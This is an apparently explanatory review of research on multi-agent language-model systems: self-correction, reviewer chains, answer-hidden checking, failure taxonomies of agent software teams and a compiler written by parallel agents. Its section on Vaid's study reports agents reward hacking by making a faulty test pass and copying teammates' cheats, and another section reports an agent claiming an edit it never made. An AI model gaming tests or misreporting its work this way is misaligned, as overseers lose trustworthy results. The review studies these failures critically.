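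VeriMAP's planner wrote mostly Python checks for both programs and olympiad problems, so the use of code doesn't by itself explain the difference between them. Running a program can show that it fails, but checking an olympiad answer may require solving the problem, unless the whole argument is in a formal language that a proof checker can read. The planner has to write its checks without knowing the answer, whereas Singh and Pawar's program had the correct figures from the start.

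## Reviewer agents: what they catch and what they miss

The reviewer in the financial pipeline had no filing to compare the report with, so it could approve an internally consistent report full of false figures. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much a model can improve its own or another agent's answer without a source to check it against.

### The dispute over self-correction

Two papers from 2023 reported gains from feedback. In Self-Refine, a model criticizes its own output and rewrites it, sometimes several times. In Reflexion, an agent writes notes on a failed attempt and uses them in the next one. Later that year, Huang and others found that models reconsidering their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, mention a further objection, that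 some published gains depended on experimenters telling the model which answers were wrong. This removes the main risk of self-correction, which is that the model will change a right answer to a wrong one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured that risk in 29 open-weight models. Each model answered a question, then received its own answer again with an instruction to reconsider it, but no new information. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

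$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h,$$

so revision helps only as long as a is below r/(r + h). The last column of the table gives this break-even point, calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
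| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, cause and effect | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 | 92% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, yes/no questions on a text | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no questions on a text | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell. False alarms had the same effect in the earlier calculation of compounding errors.

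Some of the 25.5-point gain may come from answers that the scoring program could not read the first time. The first score of 17.4% is very low for this model on school mathematics, and Zhang counts a missing or unreadable answer as wrong.

Over the whole study, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes/no questions, 10 of 28 in mathematics and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. Zhang also gave eleven models five different instructions to reconsider their yes/no answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, while stronger pressure to switch made the models change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

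A program can try to predict whether revision will help from signs in the first answer, such as the model's confidence, and revise only the answers it selects. With Qwen2.5 7B on the yes/no questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only selected answers raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder 30B on cause and effect, revising everything would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selection left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these selection results exploratory.

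Stav and colleagues tested newer models and got more favourable results. One of their tasks was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy before and after self-correction.

| Model | Logical formulas | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
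| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

On the formulas, revision made right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and made 13.25% wrong. Stav and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a model can verify an answer, and across the BBEH tasks the gains tended to be larger where verification was easier. But self-correction worked best on the logical formulas, where a pipeline needs it least because a few lines of code can check them exactly. The study compared two or three calls with one, and did not test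 whether voting would have made better use of the extra calls.

Gemini 3 Pro's gains are small partly because it made few mistakes. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to repair. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. The figures from Stav and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro repaired 9% of its wrong open answers, the lowest share of the five models, but 25% of its wrong multiple-choice answers, the second highest.

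### A chain of reviewers without sources

A separate reviewer might do better than self-correction, particularly if it runs on a stronger model. *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent had to write a blog post about Flipfloppidy, a Danish artist who doesn't exist. Most models wrote as if the artist were real. Advanced reviewing models spotted the invention almost every time, and 85% to 100% of the posts were successfully revised after their feedback. But the name Flipfloppidy is easy to doubt, and a reviewer has much less reason to question an invented cost per street lamp if the figure is plausible.

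For their January 2025 pipeline, Gosmar and Dahl used a model to generate 310 prompts meant to make a model invent facts, such as a request to describe the lost Library of Avencord and its writings from extraterrestrial visitors. A GPT-3.5 agent answered each prompt, and two GPT-4o reviewers revised the answer one after the other. The first reviewer also sent the second a note on which content looked invented. None of the agents had any documents to consult. Gosmar and Dahl corrected an error in their scoring in November 2026, and the figures here are the corrected ones.

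Another GPT-4o agent scored each version with the formula

$$H = \frac{F + G - D - E}{12},$$

where F counts factual-sounding claims, G references to real-world evidence, D disclaimers, and E explicit statements that the subject isn't real. Lower scores are better. The average fell from 0.001 for the first answer to −0.039 after one review and −0.131 after two, and it improved on 302 of the 310 prompts. The original version of the paper expressed the total improvement as 2,737%, but Gosmar and Dahl withdrew that figure because a percentage of a starting score close to zero means nothing.

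Disclaimers and explicit statements account for almost all of the improvement. They rose by 0.75 and 0.83, while factual-sounding claims fell by only 0.015 and references to evidence rose by 0.020. Gosmar and Dahl forbade the first agent to add disclaimers and told both reviewers to add them, even repetitively. The experiment therefore mostly shows that GPT-4o follows an instruction to add disclaimers. A single agent with the same instruction might have scored as well, but the study didn't test one.

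The disclaimers can themselves be false. The final answer about Avencord uses the phrases "Legend speaks of" and "widely considered a myth" for the library, but there is no such legend, because a model made up the name for the test. The reviewers replaced a false claim that the library existed with a false claim that there is a legend about it, and this change was scored as an improvement.

### The successor and its third stage

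The successor study, *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026), appeared in May 2026, and a corrected version followed in August. It used 217 realistic questions about uncertain topics and 93 requests to elaborate on something invented, such as a World Health Organization trial proving that gene editing carries no risk. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The first agent had instructions to sound certain, give specifics even where it had to extrapolate, and leave out disclaimers, and it sampled at a high temperature.

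Gosmar and Dahl chose this setup to give the reviewers plenty to correct. It also leaves more room for improvement than usual, because an ordinary assistant would express some of those doubts without a reviewer. Even so, the pipeline improved the score by only 6.1% of its possible range. Each measure in the study runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | First agent | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
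| Factual-sounding claims (F) | 0.480 | 0.429 | 0.474 |
| References to evidence (G) | 0.283 | 0.298 | 0.259 |
| Disclaimers (D) | 0.178 | 0.236 | 0.187 |
| Explicit statements about what is real (E) | 0.438 | 0.581 | 0.640 |
| Score (H) | 0.0123 | −0.0075 | −0.0080 |

The first reviewer produced 97.7% of the improvement, and the second added almost nothing. On one of the paper's alternative scores, the second reviewer undid 63% of the first one's gain. But that score also rewards visible reasoning and notes about reliability, which the second reviewer removed to leave clean text for the user, so the drop is weak evidence of lower accuracy.

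In the 2025 chain, by contrast, the second reviewer contributed about 70% of the improvement. It had to add more disclaimers, while the 2026 reviewer had to write a concise final answer. The models and prompts also differed, but the benefit of an extra reviewer seems to depend on whether it has anything new to do.

The best evidence comes from three annotators who read the final answers to the 93 requests about invented things. By majority vote, 10 answers still treated the invention as real, 56 rejected it or said it could not be verified, and 27 discussed the topic without addressing whether the thing existed. The annotators didn't agree very well. The share of answers that each judged to treat the invention as real ranged from 6.5% to 19.4%. Because they read only the final answers, their labels don't measure how many inventions the reviewer agents removed.

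The original judge, which ran on the same model as the agents, scored evasive answers poorly. It gave them an average of 0.74 for explicit statements about what is real, closer to the 0.95 it gave outright rejections than to the 0.50 it gave answers that cautiously accepted the invention. Gemma 4, a model from another family, gave the evasive answers 0.18. On the realistic questions, the judges' scores conflicted on whether the reviewers had helped, with explicit statements increasing according to the original judge but decreasing according to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Factual-sounding claims became rarer by every judge's scores, but the size of the drop ranged from 0.006 to 0.181 for the same text.

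### MARCH: checking an answer without seeing it

Giving the reviewer the source documents solves part of the problem, but if it also has the draft, it may simply agree with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, published in March 2026, hide the draft from the agent that does the checking. Their pipeline has three agents, all running on the same model with different prompts:

1. The Solver answers the user's question from a set of retrieved documents.
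2. The Proposer receives the answer and writes a question for every important number in it, so that the number is the only correct reply.
3. The Checker receives the questions and the documents, but neither the Solver's answer nor its numbers. It has to cite evidence before each reply, or state that it can't answer. It replies several times, and the most common reply counts.

A program then compares the Checker's numbers with the Solver's.

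In one published example, the user asks about a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe, and the Solver writes that 78% of patients have REM sleep behavior disorder. Suppose it had written 87% by mistake. A reviewer with the draft in its context would see 87% in a fluent sentence and 78% in a long document, and the easiest continuation would be to approve the sentence. The Checker gets only the question "What percentage of patients with Guadeloupe syndrome experience REM Sleep Behavior Disorder (RBD)?", so it has no 87 to copy. If it finds the right passage, it returns 78, and the program detects the mismatch.

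The Proposer's question can still carry over part of the Solver's claim. The Solver also wrote that 52–59% of patients have hallucinations (the medical symptom). The documents give 52% for one group of patients and 59% for another. The Proposer asked for the lower and upper ends of the range, and the Checker supplied both, so nothing tested whether the Solver was right to merge the groups. The Proposer wrote no question about a tremor rate of ">50%", perhaps because its prompt allows only plain numbers as answers. Claims without numbers, such as the patients' resistance to a standard drug, are not checked.

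Li and colleagues use the comparison to train the model. If aᵢ is the Solver's i-th number and âᵢ the Checker's, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a_i \text{ for every } i,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The Solver's answer and the Checker's reply both receive this reward, so the model is trained in both roles. People don't need to supply correct answers, but because the training rewards agreement rather than truth, two matching mistakes would also earn the full reward.

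The penalty is the same for one wrong number as for ten, which gives the model a reason to state fewer numbers. By the pⁿ formula with p = 0.95, an answer with five numbers avoids the penalty 77% of the time, one with twenty avoids it 36% of the time, and one with none always avoids it. The average number of questions did fall during training, and it fell faster when the Checker was trained too. Instructing the Proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

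Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B once on 4,721 biomedical questions and once on 9,000 general ones. The table gives the trained model's scores.

| Test | Before training | Biomedical training | General training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to sources (RAGTruth and FaithBench) | 55.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| Answers from a long document (FACTS Grounding) | 57.1% | 85.2% | 80.1% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (ContextualJudgeBench) | 29.7% | 52.3% | 51.6% |
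| Questions that need several linked facts | 19.3% | 35.7% | 37.8% |

These gains are large for a small model, but several details make them look larger than they are. Li and colleagues saved the model every 20 training steps and reported the version with the best average on the test benchmarks. For the first line, they took the untrained model's scores from a public leaderboard, while their own scores are majority verdicts over eight answers. The leaderboard score for turning data into text is 48.67% in one of their tables and 28.67% in another.

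A more useful comparison is with ordinary training on a general model of human preferences. Without MARCH, that training raised accuracy on the linked questions to 44.7% in the biomedical setting and 48.7% in the general one. Adding MARCH raised accuracy by about another five points. The gain was larger when the prompt also contained ten worked examples, from 48.5% to 61.3% with biomedical training.

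Training the Checker as well as the Solver raised the scores on the linked questions from 29.2% and 31.6% to 35.7% and 37.8%. The all-or-nothing penalty averaged 61.3% over seven tests, compared with 55.5% for a penalty proportional to the share of wrong numbers. Li and colleagues did not train a version whose Checker could see the draft, so their results support the method as a whole but do not show how much of the gain comes from hiding the draft.

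### When agents copy a rejected cheat

A reviewer can also catch a problem but fail to stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) examined this for reward hacking rather than invented facts. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code for specific test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value for that one input. In most experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, often with each submission marked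 "accepted" or "rejected".

Vaid ran 17 experiments, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance, using 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The table shows that model's results from several experiments.

| What the agent had in view | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No record, but a sentence stating that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
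| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 59 of 172 (34%) |

The reviewer approved only 1 of the 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. This experiment had no group with an empty record, so it isn't clear how many cheated because of what they saw. The right comparison rate could be 6% or 44%, depending on whether the agents also had the sentence about acceptance. The audit note is stronger evidence that rejection gives limited protection, because Vaid changed only that line and most agents still copied the cheat.

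Labels clearly matter, since agents copied a cheat far more often when it was accepted than when the same cheat was rejected. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission. They may also copy the cheat because the record shows them how to pass, as it contains the only code that does. When Vaid removed the labels from a record but left the sentence about acceptance, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 with the labels.

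Cheating also carried over to a new problem, but mainly within one context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem cheated on the next one 70% of the time, even though the new problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Starting each sub-task in a new context, as many pipelines do to save tokens, may therefore limit the spread.

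Vaid tested larger groups by building 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

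Warnings from honest teammates worked if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them. Removing them could lead agents to retry failed approaches, as SceneSmith's agents did when they lost the memory of earlier rounds. Recording the reason for a rejection without the rejected code might avoid both problems, but Vaid did not test this.

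## ChatDev and its successors: how agent software teams fail

Vaid's agents each solved one short programming problem at a time. In two earlier systems, from 2023, agents played the staff of a software company and worked together to write whole applications. Researchers later read the logs of these and similar teams to find out why such teams fail so often.

### Two companies made of agents

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development into design, coding and testing, and each phase into smaller jobs. Two agents share each job. An instructor gives directions, an assistant carries them out, and they exchange messages until they agree on a result. In code review, for example, a reviewer instructs a programmer. In testing, a tester passes on the error messages from running the program. A job also ends after ten rounds, or when two revisions in a row leave the code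 unchanged. Agents in later phases receive only the agreed result, not the discussion behind it.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaces conversation between agents with documents, because information can get distorted as free-form messages pass from one agent to the next. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a list of files and interfaces, a project manager hands out the work, engineers write the code, and a quality engineer writes tests. All documents go into a shared pool. Each agent takes the kinds of document its role needs and starts work once it has them all.

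In MetaGPT's first version, agents reviewed code without running it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues therefore had the engineer agent write and run unit tests, with up to three retries to repair the code. This raised success on two collections of short programming problems by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points. On larger applications, human corrections fell from 2.25 to 0.83 per application.

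Each paper reports that its own system beats the other. In Hong's test of seven applications, MetaGPT's programs averaged 3.75 out of 4 for running properly, and ChatDev's averaged 2.25. In Qian's test, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. The tasks were different, and Qian and colleagues ran every system on ChatGPT-3.5, so neither result shows which design is better.

### Asking before answering

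Code can contain hallucinations too, such as a call to a module the program never imports, or a placeholder where a function should be. Qian and colleagues noticed that these errors often appear when an instruction is vague. In their remedy, "communicative dehallucination", the assistant asks for missing details before it answers.

Suppose a reviewer writes that a board game doesn't draw its board correctly. With this method, the programmer first asks for something specific, such as the exact name of the library and class it should use, and revises the code only after the reviewer answers. Without the method, it would normally reply with new code at once. The pair deals with one problem at a time, so several problems take several rounds.

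The ablation removed parts of ChatDev or stopped it early. Similarity to the request is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the request and the code.

| Version of ChatDev | Programs without placeholders | Programs that run | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after writing code | 41.0% | 77.0% | 0.796 |
| Stopped after completing code | 62.5% | 74.0% | 0.798 |
| Stopped after review | 57.5% | 81.0% | 0.798 |
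| Full system | 56.0% | 88.0% | 0.802 |
| Full system without the questions | 47.0% | 84.0% | 0.798 |
| Full system without role descriptions | 54.0% | 58.0% | 0.739 |

The questions helped mostly by reducing placeholders. Removing the role descriptions lowered the share of programs that ran far more than removing the questions did. Some of that effect probably comes from ordinary instructions in the roles. For example, the programmer agent built graphical interfaces when instructed to prefer them, but wrote command-line programs without that instruction. Review and testing got more programs to run but also left more of them with placeholders.

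Asking the instructor a question makes an instruction more specific but not more accurate. The instructor runs on the same model as the assistant and can't go back to the user, so it may invent the detail it supplies. Testing is the exception, because error messages provide outside evidence. None of the three measures shows whether a program does its job. A chess game that allows illegal moves can still run, contain no placeholders and closely resemble the request.

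### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, checked whether the programs worked. On requests for familiar programs such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Sudoku, ChatDev got 33% right and MetaGPT 40%. Four other systems were tested on different tasks and succeeded on 13% to 59% of them.

To find out why, the researchers collected more than 200 traces (complete logs of runs), averaging over 15,000 lines each. The traces came from seven frameworks: ChatDev, MetaGPT, AG2 (the new name for AutoGen), HyperAgent (which repairs software), a team built for the AppWorld benchmark (with one agent per app), and the general-purpose systems Magentic-One and OpenManus. Working without a preset list of failure types, annotators described what went wrong in about 150 traces from the first five frameworks, then grouped the descriptions into types.

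Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. On the first five traces, κ was only 0.24. After the annotators had rewritten the definitions together, it reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five. In a further test on traces from Magentic-One and OpenManus, which had played no part in writing the definitions, κ was 0.79. The definitions therefore seem usable beyond the systems they came from. A model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the remaining traces. In a comparison with the human labels, it found 77% of the failures.

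| Group | Failure type | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Repeating completed steps | 17.1% |
| | Violating the task's requirements | 11.0% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 9.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 3.3% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 0.5% |
| Coordination between agents | Acting against its own reasoning | 14.0% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 11.6% |
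| | Drifting away from the task | 7.2% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.3% |
| | Withholding information | 1.7% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 7.8% |
| | Missing or incomplete check | 6.8% |
| | Incorrect check | 6.7% |

These percentages are shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. They are consistent with a total of 601 labels, about three per trace, of which 103 (17.1%) are for repeated steps. If each type of failure counts at most once per trace, roughly half of the traces contained a repeated step.

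The ranking isn't very stable. Another diagram in the same paper, apparently left over from an earlier count, gives percentages consistent with a total of 191 labels, with repeated steps at only 11.5% and incorrect checks at 13.6%. The public dataset, *MAD*, now has 1,642 traces.

### A login that kept failing

One published trace comes from the AppWorld team, in which a supervisor agent directs agents that each operate one app.

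1. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password.
2. The phone agent opened the app's documentation, which defines the username as the account's phone number.
3. It tried to log in with the email address anyway.
4. The app returned the message "Invalid credentials".
5. The phone agent reported that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct username and password.

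The supervisor didn't ask what was wrong with them. More failed logins followed, and so the task failed.

Cemri and colleagues use this trace as an example of withholding information, because the phone agent had the required format in its context and didn't pass it on. A single misunderstanding can fit several labels. Here, the phone agent also acted against what it had just read, the supervisor didn't ask for clarification, and the later logins repeated a step that had already failed.

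ChatDev's method might not have prevented this failure. The phone agent asked for different credentials when it should have asked for a phone number, and the supervisor had access to the user's contact details. The external check also worked, but its message was too vague to lead to a repair. I-Design's validator, by contrast, returns the list of permitted prepositions when an agent uses a wrong one.

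### Repeating, forgetting and not stopping

In one HyperAgent run on a bug in matplotlib, a plotting library, the planning agent twice wrote the same paragraph about finding the cause of an error, and the agent that searches the code twice wrote the same search plan. Cemri and colleagues attribute repeated steps to rigid rules about whose turn it is. Such repeats are of actions, not of suggestions as in the long lists of research ideas. Annotators had to judge whether a repeat was unnecessary, a looser test than Chen and colleagues' rule that the same call must return the same result.

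Lost history can't explain most of the repeated steps here, although it made agents repeat work in several of the systems described earlier. Only 20 labels are for lost history, so if each type counts once per trace, at least 83 of the 103 traces with repeated steps had no such label. Across traces, repeated steps correlate more strongly with not recognizing when to stop (0.55) than with lost history (0.27). A run that goes on too long has more time to repeat itself, although annotators may sometimes have given both labels to the same passage.

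Lost history can still waste a lot of work. In another HyperAgent run, an agent was testing a repair to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The test needed a second library, lightgbm, which wasn't installed, so the agent rewrote the test to run without lightgbm. It then had to reinstall scikit-learn, and afterwards it told the planner that lightgbm was missing and gave instructions for installing it, as if it had never rewritten the test.

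The clearest example of agents failing to stop comes from AG2. A math question about ribbon for gift bows left out how much ribbon there was and how much each bow needed. The assistant correctly replied that nobody could solve it. Its partner sent a standard message telling it to keep solving and put the result in a box. The assistant explained again that it needed more information and received the same message.

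Some runs stop too early instead. In a HyperAgent run on the web framework Flask, an editing agent reported a change it hadn't made, and a test failed because the old code was still there. The two kinds of stopping error together account for 17.6% of the labels.

### Checks that cover too little

Missing and incorrect checks make up another 13.5%. Checks probably let errors through more often than that, because Cemri and colleagues attribute a failure to where it began, even if a later check missed it.

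ChatDev's chess program passed every review and still accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agents had checked superficial things, such as whether the code compiled and had comments. MetaGPT's agents wrote tests for their chess program, but the published tests for knights, bishops, rooks, queens and kings each check only that the program accepts a legal move. A program that allowed every move would pass them all. Running tests is an external check, but agents that misunderstand or simplify the task can write tests with the same gap as their code.

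The agents left even simple arithmetic unchecked. An AG2 agent had to find a missing quiz score from eight known scores and an average of 70. It counted ten quizzes instead of nine, so it answered 130 when the correct answer was 60.

### Changing the team or the model

Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev without changing its model, GPT-4o. In the first, they rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent in a pair could end a conversation, and told the reviewing agents to look for task-specific edge cases. In the second, they replaced the one-way sequence with a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program had satisfied every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

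They also made two new versions of AG2's mathematics team. One had a clearer prompt with a section on verification. The other had one agent to solve the problem, one to write code and one to check. Only the checking agent could end the run.

| System and task | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 applications | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short programming problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
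| AG2 with GPT-4, school mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, school mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The ChatDev gain amounts to only five more correct applications, with the count rising from 8 to 11 and then to 13. Even if the looped version solved all eight of the original's tasks and five more, an exact test would give p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The AG2 results are more reliable because they come from six runs of 200 problems. New prompts helped with both models, but the new structure made a significant difference only with GPT-4o.

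Cemri and colleagues conclude from this that many failures come from the design of the team, and they conjecture that better models won't be enough to remove them. The experiments support the conclusion but don't test the conjecture, which would require putting a much stronger model into an unchanged team. The closest they come is with AG2, whose original version did equally well with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but those two models are close in ability.

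The individual traces suggest that the conjecture is right for some failures and doubtful for others. In the ribbon run, the assistant's answer was already correct, and a better one couldn't have helped much if its partner kept sending the same message. The phone agent had the right format available but used the wrong one, a kind of mistake that a stronger model should make less often.

In later work with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied their fourteen types of failure to agents handling IT incidents. Runs with Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 types, compared with 5.3 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. But incorrect verification was nearly universal, and agents still had trouble recognizing when to stop. The researchers recommend using ordinary code to determine when a run ends, and requiring evidence such as a cleared alert before an agent can mark a problem as solved.

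Weak checking also appears in a run with Claude Opus 4.6. In one of the prediction-market questions that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov examined, later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. This single case shows only that the failure still occurs.

### What successful runs have in common with failed ones

A count of the mistakes in failed runs doesn't tell a developer which ones matter, because successful runs may contain the same mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) compares failed and successful runs for agents that debate an answer over several rounds. The agent teams attempted 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, and got 3,543 wrong. The researchers built a taxonomy of communication failures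 from the 3,211 wrong runs that lasted more than one round. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, did most of the labelling, and the labels matched those of human annotators well.

They then labelled 500 successful debates on the non-programming tasks, without telling the model how each had ended. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error.

| Failure | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
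| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination failure | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to correct an error | 37% | 94% |

Someone who looked only at the failed debates would have attributed about a third of them to reasoning errors, but those errors were just as common in debates that ended well. The last line is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct an error.

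Overall, discussion also corrected more answers than it made wrong. A wrong first-round majority became a right final answer in 20.7% of debates, and a right majority became a wrong final answer in 3.6%. The ethics questions were the exception, with 3.3% corrected and 12.3% made wrong.

It's hard to tell from this study whether the failures of 2025 persist. The debating agents agreed too early, which resembles stopping too early, and they often ignored corrections. But ignoring another agent's input accounted for only 1 of Cemri's 601 labels, presumably because agents that write software spend less time answering each other's arguments. Pitre and colleagues say their debates don't fully represent software teams, so we can't tell from them whether repeated steps or lost history have become rarer. Their agents also ran on open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, not on the strongest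 models of 2026.

Another taxonomy from the same month, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), has no category for repeated steps, lost history or restarted conversations. It treats these as failures of a shared process that don't arise when each agent has its own context. This seems too strong for repeated steps, since Chen and colleagues found many loops in agents working alone.

Failure counts also depend on who labels the failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that models acting as judges could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions. It also found that different models fail in different ways, so a record of one model's failures may not apply to another.

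Controlled comparisons are better evidence about causes. Pitre and colleagues changed one feature of a team at a time and kept the questions the same. On questions that need several linked facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Teams with a hierarchy switched back and forth between answers less, but they weren't right more often.

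Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect either, although removing them from ChatDev had cut the share of programs that ran from 88% to 58%. ChatDev's roles included practical instructions, such as looking carefully for bugs, which may have mattered more than the job titles.

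## Sixteen agents write a C compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on the same code for two weeks. They had no manager, no way to message each other, and almost none of the job titles and fixed phases that ChatDev and MetaGPT gave their agents. Their task was to write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the programming language C into instructions a processor can run. The compiler they produced is 100,000 lines of Rust code and can build Linux 6.9 for three families of processor.

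The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote 140 million tokens, or about 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler, so most of their output must have been reasoning, commands and code they later replaced.

### The loop and the lock files

Each agent ran in an endless loop:

1. A script starts a new session in a fresh container (an isolated environment on the computer) and gives it the same standing prompt. The prompt tells the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of them and continue until the result is perfect.
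2. The agent copies the shared code repository, reads the progress notes that earlier sessions left there, and chooses a problem.
3. It claims the problem by adding a small text file to a folder called "current_tasks". The file might be named "parse_if_statement.txt".
4. It writes code and runs tests, then merges in the other agents' changes, sends its own to the shared repository and deletes the lock file.
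5. The session ends and the script starts the next one.

The folder of lock files is a simple form of shared state. It works because Git, the program that manages the repository, rejects changes from an agent whose copy is out of date. If two agents claim the same task at once, the second has to update its copy, finds the lock file already there and picks another task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later team of 1,000 agents that claimed tasks in a shared database instead.

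A lock prevents duplicate work only if both agents give the job the same name. If one agent claims "parse_if_statement" and another claims "if_else_parsing", Git will accept both. Similarly, a program that rejects only exact duplicates in a list of ideas will miss an idea repeated in different words.

Nobody assigned the tasks. Each agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, and when it got stuck it often kept a document of failed approaches for later sessions to read. Lattner (2026), the engineer who built the C compiler Clang, notes in his review *The Claude C Compiler* that the first major change to the repository laid out the basic architecture, following the standard textbook structure. The agents therefore seem to have had a complete outline to fill in from the start.

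### Tests as feedback

Carlini spent most of the effort on tests, because an agent in such a loop will work towards passing whatever tests it is given. Carlini drew them from existing compiler test suites and from open-source programs that the compiler had to build. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Carlini wrote new tests for it.

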